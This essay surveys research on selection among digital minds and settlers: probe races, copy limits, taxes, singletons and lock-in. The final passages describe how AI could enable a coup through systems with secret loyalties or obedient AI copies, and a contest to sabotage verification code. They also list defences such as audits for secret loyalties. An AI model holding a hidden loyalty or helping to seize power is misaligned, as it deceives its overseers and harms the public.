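Going from 10 kg to 100 kg gets the probe to its target about 5,000 years earlier on a million-year journey. That hardly matters to a civilisation with no rivals, but in a race for a particular star any lead is enough to win. Sandberg finds that if two groups start together with the same technology and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins every target by sending the same probes to the same places and using its extra resources to make them faster.

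Other physical limits stop this contest before it can consume everything, because once both sides' probes reach the maximum speed, extra resources can't make them any faster. A probe has to slow down when it arrives, and at 86.6% of light speed even a perfect rocket needs a launch mass 3.7 times its payload. For a fusion rocket, the calculated ratio is about 64,000. At these speeds, collisions with dust are explosive, and thin interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation. A cube-shaped probe one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin one could go faster.

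Sandberg concludes that settlers would use only a very small part of the resources they could reach to power the expansion. By Sandberg's figures, one solar system's worth of mass could send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. In the discussion with Wei Dai, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses, without much confidence, that racers would burn only a small fraction of their resources even if they made no agreement.

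Wei Dai replies that racers at the speed limit could still compete by sending more ships, including warships. Sandberg also allows for this, since the weaker side might launch huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that a rival's probe fails and one of its own arrives first. The two-galaxy model fits this kind of race better than a race for speed, since each additional ship may win a little more territory.

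The length of each journey also affects how strongly selection can act. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one trip, so settlers must advance in many short stages. In the example above, each stage covers 60 light years. A rare type with a 5% advantage needs about 370 generations to take over, so it would do so within about 22,000 light years, less than a quarter of the way across our galaxy. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, as Sandberg thinks possible, the whole journey counts as one generation. Selection would then have few generations in which to remove the first settlers' original values.

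Some stops to gather resources would help even in Sandberg's model. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends its probes straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years by the direct route, but can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches faster probes. The richer group could have used the same strategy, so its mistake was to leave the nearby stars unclaimed.

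Waiting for better technology can also be worthwhile. Over a billion light years, gaining one billionth of light speed makes up for a year's delay. But a group that expects to lose a fair race has a reason to launch early and in secret, and a rival that fears this may not want to wait.

Settlers could also waste resources by using them too soon. Sandberg cites a calculation that civilisations could get up to 10^30 times as much from the same resources by saving them for the far future. Settlers who feared that a neighbour would take their reserves might use them up early, even if every probe had used few resources to travel.

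## What could stop or redirect selection

An unbreakable rule would benefit all settlers who burn their reserves because they fear a neighbour, and all minds that give up leisure only because their rivals do. Bostrom thinks such a rule could work either by preventing minds without eudaemonic traits (consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake) from arising, or by changing conditions so that minds with those traits multiply at least as fast as their rivals.

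### Copying without errors

An operator can check that a copy matches its original before running it. Suppose one copy in 1,000 contains an error, and each check independently misses one error in 1,000. After three checks, one copy in a trillion would be faulty and undetected. A population that made a billion copies a week would run a faulty one about every 19 years, and a fourth check would lengthen that to about 19,000 years. Bostrom thinks biological parents could do something similar by scanning every embryo for mutations, or by cloning, which avoids reshuffling genes.

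Perfect copying prevents mutation, but not the changes that come from ageing, learning or new abilities. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" against unwelcome changes. Before altering themselves, people would give someone they trust the power to undo the alteration, and an upload could appoint an unaltered copy of itself. This would help people who worry about losing their values, but someone who wants to become a pure worker has no reason to sign. To rule out such changes altogether, a society might have to ban enhancement, personal experiments and new forms of social organisation, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

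He also doubts that stopping new variants would be enough, because some people alive today would gladly upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. Among the 1,000 scanned people in the earlier example, one person with unusually low demands supplied almost the whole workforce. Suppose a screening programme catches 99% of such people, so that they start at one in 100 million instead of one in a million. If they have a selection advantage of 5% per generation, the screening delays their takeover by about 92 generations, which is less than two years if each generation takes a week.

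Screening is more promising for designed AI, because developers do not have to start from the existing mix of human temperaments. They could refuse to build any system that wants to multiply, but this could fail if even one developer built such a system. Bostrom supports laws against building powerful AI that is hostile to human values, though only as a supplement to other measures.

### Limits on copying

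A government could instead control how many copies people make. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, since otherwise a few people would have enormous numbers of children they could not support. They suggest that societies might require a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs or issue a quota of permits. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with that ability, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

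A bond would act much like a minimum income. Suppose the law guarantees every copy $30 a day for as long as it runs, and safe investments pay 5% a year. Whoever makes a copy must set aside $219,000 to produce that income. If the copy lives on the bond and hands over its wages, the investor earns 5% when the wage is $30 a day, but only about 2.3% at $14. So copying stops once the wage falls to around $30. In the earlier example with a fixed stock of tools and land, the population would stop growing at about 1,100 workers instead of 10,000.

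A quota of 1,100 permits would keep the wage at the same level, but selection might continue. If owners can sell their permits, a lineage that lives on $12 a day can bid up to $18 a day for one, while a lineage that wants $25 can bid only $5. The frugal lineage would end up with nearly all the permits, and the sellers would get most of the benefit from higher wages. Banning permit sales would better protect the mix of lineages, but it would also keep some less productive workers in their jobs.

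Without limits on copying, a basic income would not protect humans for long. Suppose a government divides $1 billion a day equally among 10 million people, who get $100 each. If one of them makes a copy of themselves and the number of copies doubles every week, there will be about a billion copies after 30 weeks, and everyone will get less than $1 a day. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient benefits could be even worse for humans, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

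Elections would also favor people who copy themselves if every copy got a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might have to share their vote with their copies, so that someone who made 999 copies would be left with a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced minds. Those minds would have done nothing wrong, but giving them full voting rights would reward whoever made them.

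Any limit needs enforcement because a voluntary one favours people who ignore it, as Hardin argued about family size. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers that are powerful enough to run minds. A digital mind could inspect a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then delete its memory of everything else. If the inspector's code were public, the machine's owner could check how it worked. However, wider use of encryption might make some activities easier to hide.

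### Taxes and subsidies

Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans on particular kinds of mind. If uploads can do many tasks more cheaply by outsourcing their mental functions, a ban on outsourcing would be very wasteful. A tax would limit outsourcing to the tasks where it helps most, and the revenue could subsidise eudaemonic minds.

Suppose the eudaemonic agents and pure workers from the earlier example, whose wealth grows by 1% and 3% a year, live in one country and start out equally rich. A yearly tax of 1% on the workers' wealth, paid to the eudaemonic agents, makes both groups' wealth grow by 2% a year, so each keeps half of the total. If the government waits a century before acting, a yearly tax of only about 0.25% is enough to keep the eudaemonic share from falling further, but by then that share is down to 12%.

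Bostrom would restrict only those non-eudaemonic agents that shrink the total resources available to eudaemonic ones. He compares the harmless ones to the many other species that benefit humans. For example, robots that own property but feel nothing might reduce eudaemonic agents' share of wealth while increasing the amount those agents own.

Someone might object that people who value eudaemonic minds can pay for them without a subsidy. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the market would preserve enough of them:

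- Property rights may fail. Powerful agents could rob eudaemonic ones outright or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Theft could go in both directions, but the more productive side would probably gain on balance.
- Values may change between generations. If 1% of eudaemonic agents' successors lose their eudaemonic preferences in each generation, and nobody converts in the other direction, half of a line has changed after 69 generations. With weekly copying, that takes about 16 months.
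- The survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a $100 donation gives each of a million people a benefit worth a tenth of a cent. The total benefit is $1,000, but the donor gets back a tenth of a cent, so self-interested people will not donate.

The public goods argument holds even if nobody steals and nobody's values change. But it supports a subsidy only if many people care whether eudaemonic minds exist in the far future, and it does little to establish how large the subsidy should be.

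### Could secure property be enough?

If courts protected everyone's property, slower-growing types could keep all their wealth even as their share of the total fell towards zero. Bostrom accepts that, under strict enforcement, they might lose out only on resources they had never owned.

Humans could be rich even with a tiny share of a much larger economy. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, or 99.99% to those digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the most total well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it may be at least 90% as good as owning everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times the output of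 the whole world today.

Such a settlement would be hard to maintain. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened at their historical rate on the timescale of fast digital minds, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If there is one upheaval per century of experience and most minds run 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, upheavals come about every five weeks, and an 80-year human life includes 800 of them. Even if humans had a 99% chance of keeping their property each time, their chance of keeping it through all 800 would be about 0.03%. Upheavals may be far rarer than this, because digital minds would also have reason to want stable property, but humans would need the rate to fall by a very large factor.

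Bostrom thinks that alliances in a war over resources would probably include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents. If minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan them, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on terms that protected them for good. But many other eudaemonic agents could lose everything in the process.

Owners could also try to keep up by saving. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses Christiano's argument that selection favours patience, so people who care about the distant future would accumulate influence. Tomasik accepts that far-sighted altruists might survive but doubts that they would outgrow their rivals. Companies and armed forces also plan ahead, and an egoist who expects to live for a billion years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist. Tomasik therefore expects altruists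 to remain a minority, much as they are among powerful people today.

### Why a local rule may fail

In the tax example, the country that keeps its two groups equally wealthy grows by 2% a year, while a neighbour inhabited only by pure workers grows by 3%. If the two countries start out equally rich, the neighbour is about 2.7 times as rich after a century. Bostrom concludes that selection would reappear among states instead of individuals. The first country might abandon its policy before it fell behind, because its leaders could foresee this.

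Digital minds would leave much less time to respond. Shulman considers economies that double every few weeks. If two countries start with economies of equal size, and one doubles every four weeks while its more careful neighbour doubles every five, the first economy will be about six times as large as the second after a year. The faster-growing country might then be strong enough to disarm its neighbour, regardless of the neighbour's laws on copying.

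States today do not always copy whatever is most competitive. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and might make them richer. Rules on human cloning are also similar across very different countries, even without a world government. These cases show that restraint can spread and last for decades when states give up little by it. They are less reassuring where restraint might leave a state at a sixfold disadvantage in power within a year.

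Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors that could outcompete it if it were less productive. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he writes that the powers it needs include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A moral code might also qualify if everyone followed it and treated others better for following it. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

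Bostrom imagines a fairly unobtrusive machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves its inhabitants to pursue their own goals. It could permit new ways of life and step in only if one of them threatened its constitution.

Space makes enforcement harder, because help or punishment could take thousands of years to arrive. Bostrom proposes that every ship should carry settlers who want to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass on that desire, with checks that become stricter as technology improves. If the chance of defection is 1% for the first colony in a line and falls tenfold with each later one, the chance that any of them defects is only about 1.1%. However, each colony's chance of defecting has to fall faster than the number of colonies rises, because a single defector could start a new race. The singleton could also postpone settlement until it had the technology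 to keep its settlers loyal.

### How copies could build a singleton

Emulations could make central control much easier. Shulman describes a government that makes billions of copies of one loyal emulation to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and replaces them before their loyalties can change. There could be as many of these copies as there are other inhabitants. The government could use them to enforce limits on copying, to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

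Two governments that distrust each other could use the same method to check compliance with a treaty. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams with copies from each side's lineage. The teams would run inside a program whose code both sides could read, and all members would see the same evidence. Any member could independently alert the outside world to a violation. Messages would be short and public, which would make it hard to hide military secrets in them, and the inspectors would regularly return to their saved states and forget what they had seen. More lineages could join over time until the system covered the world.

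Inspection teams drawn from several lineages are safer than teams from one lineage, because copies of one mind share its blind spots. If ten inspectors from unrelated lineages each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a violation, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. Ten copies of one inspector might all miss it half the time.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values would unite a whole civilisation. Shulman's treaty system partly avoids this objection, since the lineages can keep different values as long as they trust the inspections. But they still have to agree to the treaty, and each might hope to gain more by continuing to compete.

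Shulman notes that competition could give emulations quite inhuman values before they form a singleton, which would then preserve those values. He suggests choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully, so that whoever eventually builds a singleton has benevolent aims.

### Three ways out of competition

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that the inhabitants may well approve of such a world once they live in it. He says a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defence could prevent an evolutionary future.

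A world government could arise by agreement or conquest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. That is probably too high, because a country that started at 15% and grew by the same factor relative to everyone else as Britain did would reach about 76%. Even a country with 95% of world output might not be able to conquer states with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence.

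Coordination can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting positions and moved one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers watched for cheating themselves, which was easier because they could readily see an intruder in someone's spot. Illegal copies of a digital mind on a hidden computer would not be easy to see.

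States may also fail to agree because they cannot trust each other to keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the land, but the extra land might make it strong enough to demand the rest. Assadi discusses several remedies, including large deposits that a country loses if it breaks the treaty, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement.

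A 2015 contest showed how one side might sabotage such a machine. Programmers had to write code that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Better technology may therefore help cheats as much as inspectors.

If defence were strong enough, each group could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after farming had spread across the continents, because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. But competing groups would have to survive until then to benefit from this isolation.

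Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of these has a probability of 60%, the result is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. This is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. To get below 1% with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 21%, so someone would need to be nearly 80% confident that each remedy would appear if the earlier ones did not. Someone who is almost certain that a single remedy will appear can also dismiss the risk.

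The second and third probabilities must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. Whatever prevented a world government, such as deep distrust, would probably make coordination less likely too. If it raises the chance that coordination fails from 60% to 90%, the result rises from 22% to about 32%. The figures also assume that neither extinction nor a takeover by uncontrolled AI comes first. A 10% chance of either would lower the 22% to about 19%.

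The bound depends on the premise that competition will produce an evolutionary future if all three remedies fail. Someone who gives this premise an 80% chance should reduce 22% to about 17%. The formula does not measure how good or bad that future would be, which Assadi leaves open. It is mainly useful for showing how much confidence one needs to rule such a future out.

### Tyranny, stagnation and lock-in

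When one country adopts a ruinous system, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton would remove all these protections. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global dictatorship could safely let science and the economy stagnate because it would have no rivals to fear. It might even prefer stagnation, because a ruler who forbids all change does not have to work out which changes are dangerous.

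Hanson argues that selection among digital minds would be good for civilisation. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he writes that the dominant world culture has too little variety and faces too little competition, so it is drifting towards habits that cannot sustain it, such as very low fertility. In his view, digital minds that could multiply freely and choose their own ways of life would restore the pressure to adapt. He thinks keeping them subservient to humans and tied to human culture looks a lot like slavery, and he doubts that governments could manage cultural change well.

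His criticism of governments is the stronger half of this argument, because a singleton would have no rival to expose its mistakes in choosing which traits to protect. But selection would correct only mistakes that made a culture less able to survive or spread. If consciousness or enjoyment brought no advantage, selection would not restore it. One reader asks whether a future devoted to keeping empty houses spotless would be worth having, even if its minds were very well adapted. Another doubts that a culture fit enough to dominate the world would let weaker humans keep useful resources.

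Mistakes would matter more if a singleton could last almost indefinitely, which researchers call lock-in. According to *What is Lock-In?*, the physicist Jess Riedel defines lock-in as a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose values do not change. Assadi draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper Riedel wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, to explain why AGI could preserve a set of values far better than any earlier institution. Books decay and people interpret them differently, while rulers die and their successors disagree with them. An AGI system could store a detailed record of its goals, run without ageing and return to an earlier saved state if its goals drifted.

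The storage problem looks solvable. Suppose five sites each hold a copy of a constitution, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in any year. Once a year, the sites compare their copies and replace any that differ from the majority. The original text is safe unless at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 100 million years. With seven sites, a majority would be corrupted about once in 29 billion years. These figures assume that copies are corrupted independently, so they don't apply if someone attacks every site at once.

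Preserving a government is harder than preserving a text. Officials who keep resetting to an old saved state may understand a changing world less and less, but if they keep their experience, their interpretation of the constitution may drift. A singleton that could not cope with a new problem might break up, and selection would then resume among the pieces. The case that values could last for a very long time is therefore stronger than the case that a government could competently carry them out for just as long.

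*Here Are The Pathways* cites 2025 research by Davidson and others on how someone might use AI to seize this kind of power in a coup. A developer might give widely used systems a secret loyalty to one person, or a leader might use openly loyal systems and better surveillance. A human dictator needs soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, but identical loyal AI copies might never refuse. Possible defences include audits for secret loyalties, protection against tampering with training data, and legal limits on surveillance. Limits on surveillance would conflict with Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to monitor private computers for illegal copying.

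Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a settlement might last without a dictator if most digital minds lived well and wanted to preserve it, including when they designed their successors. But they ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent to it. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, yet many people would object to engineering that respect into children's genes. In a later paper, they say that consent alone cannot reliably protect AI systems, partly because a developer can engineer it.
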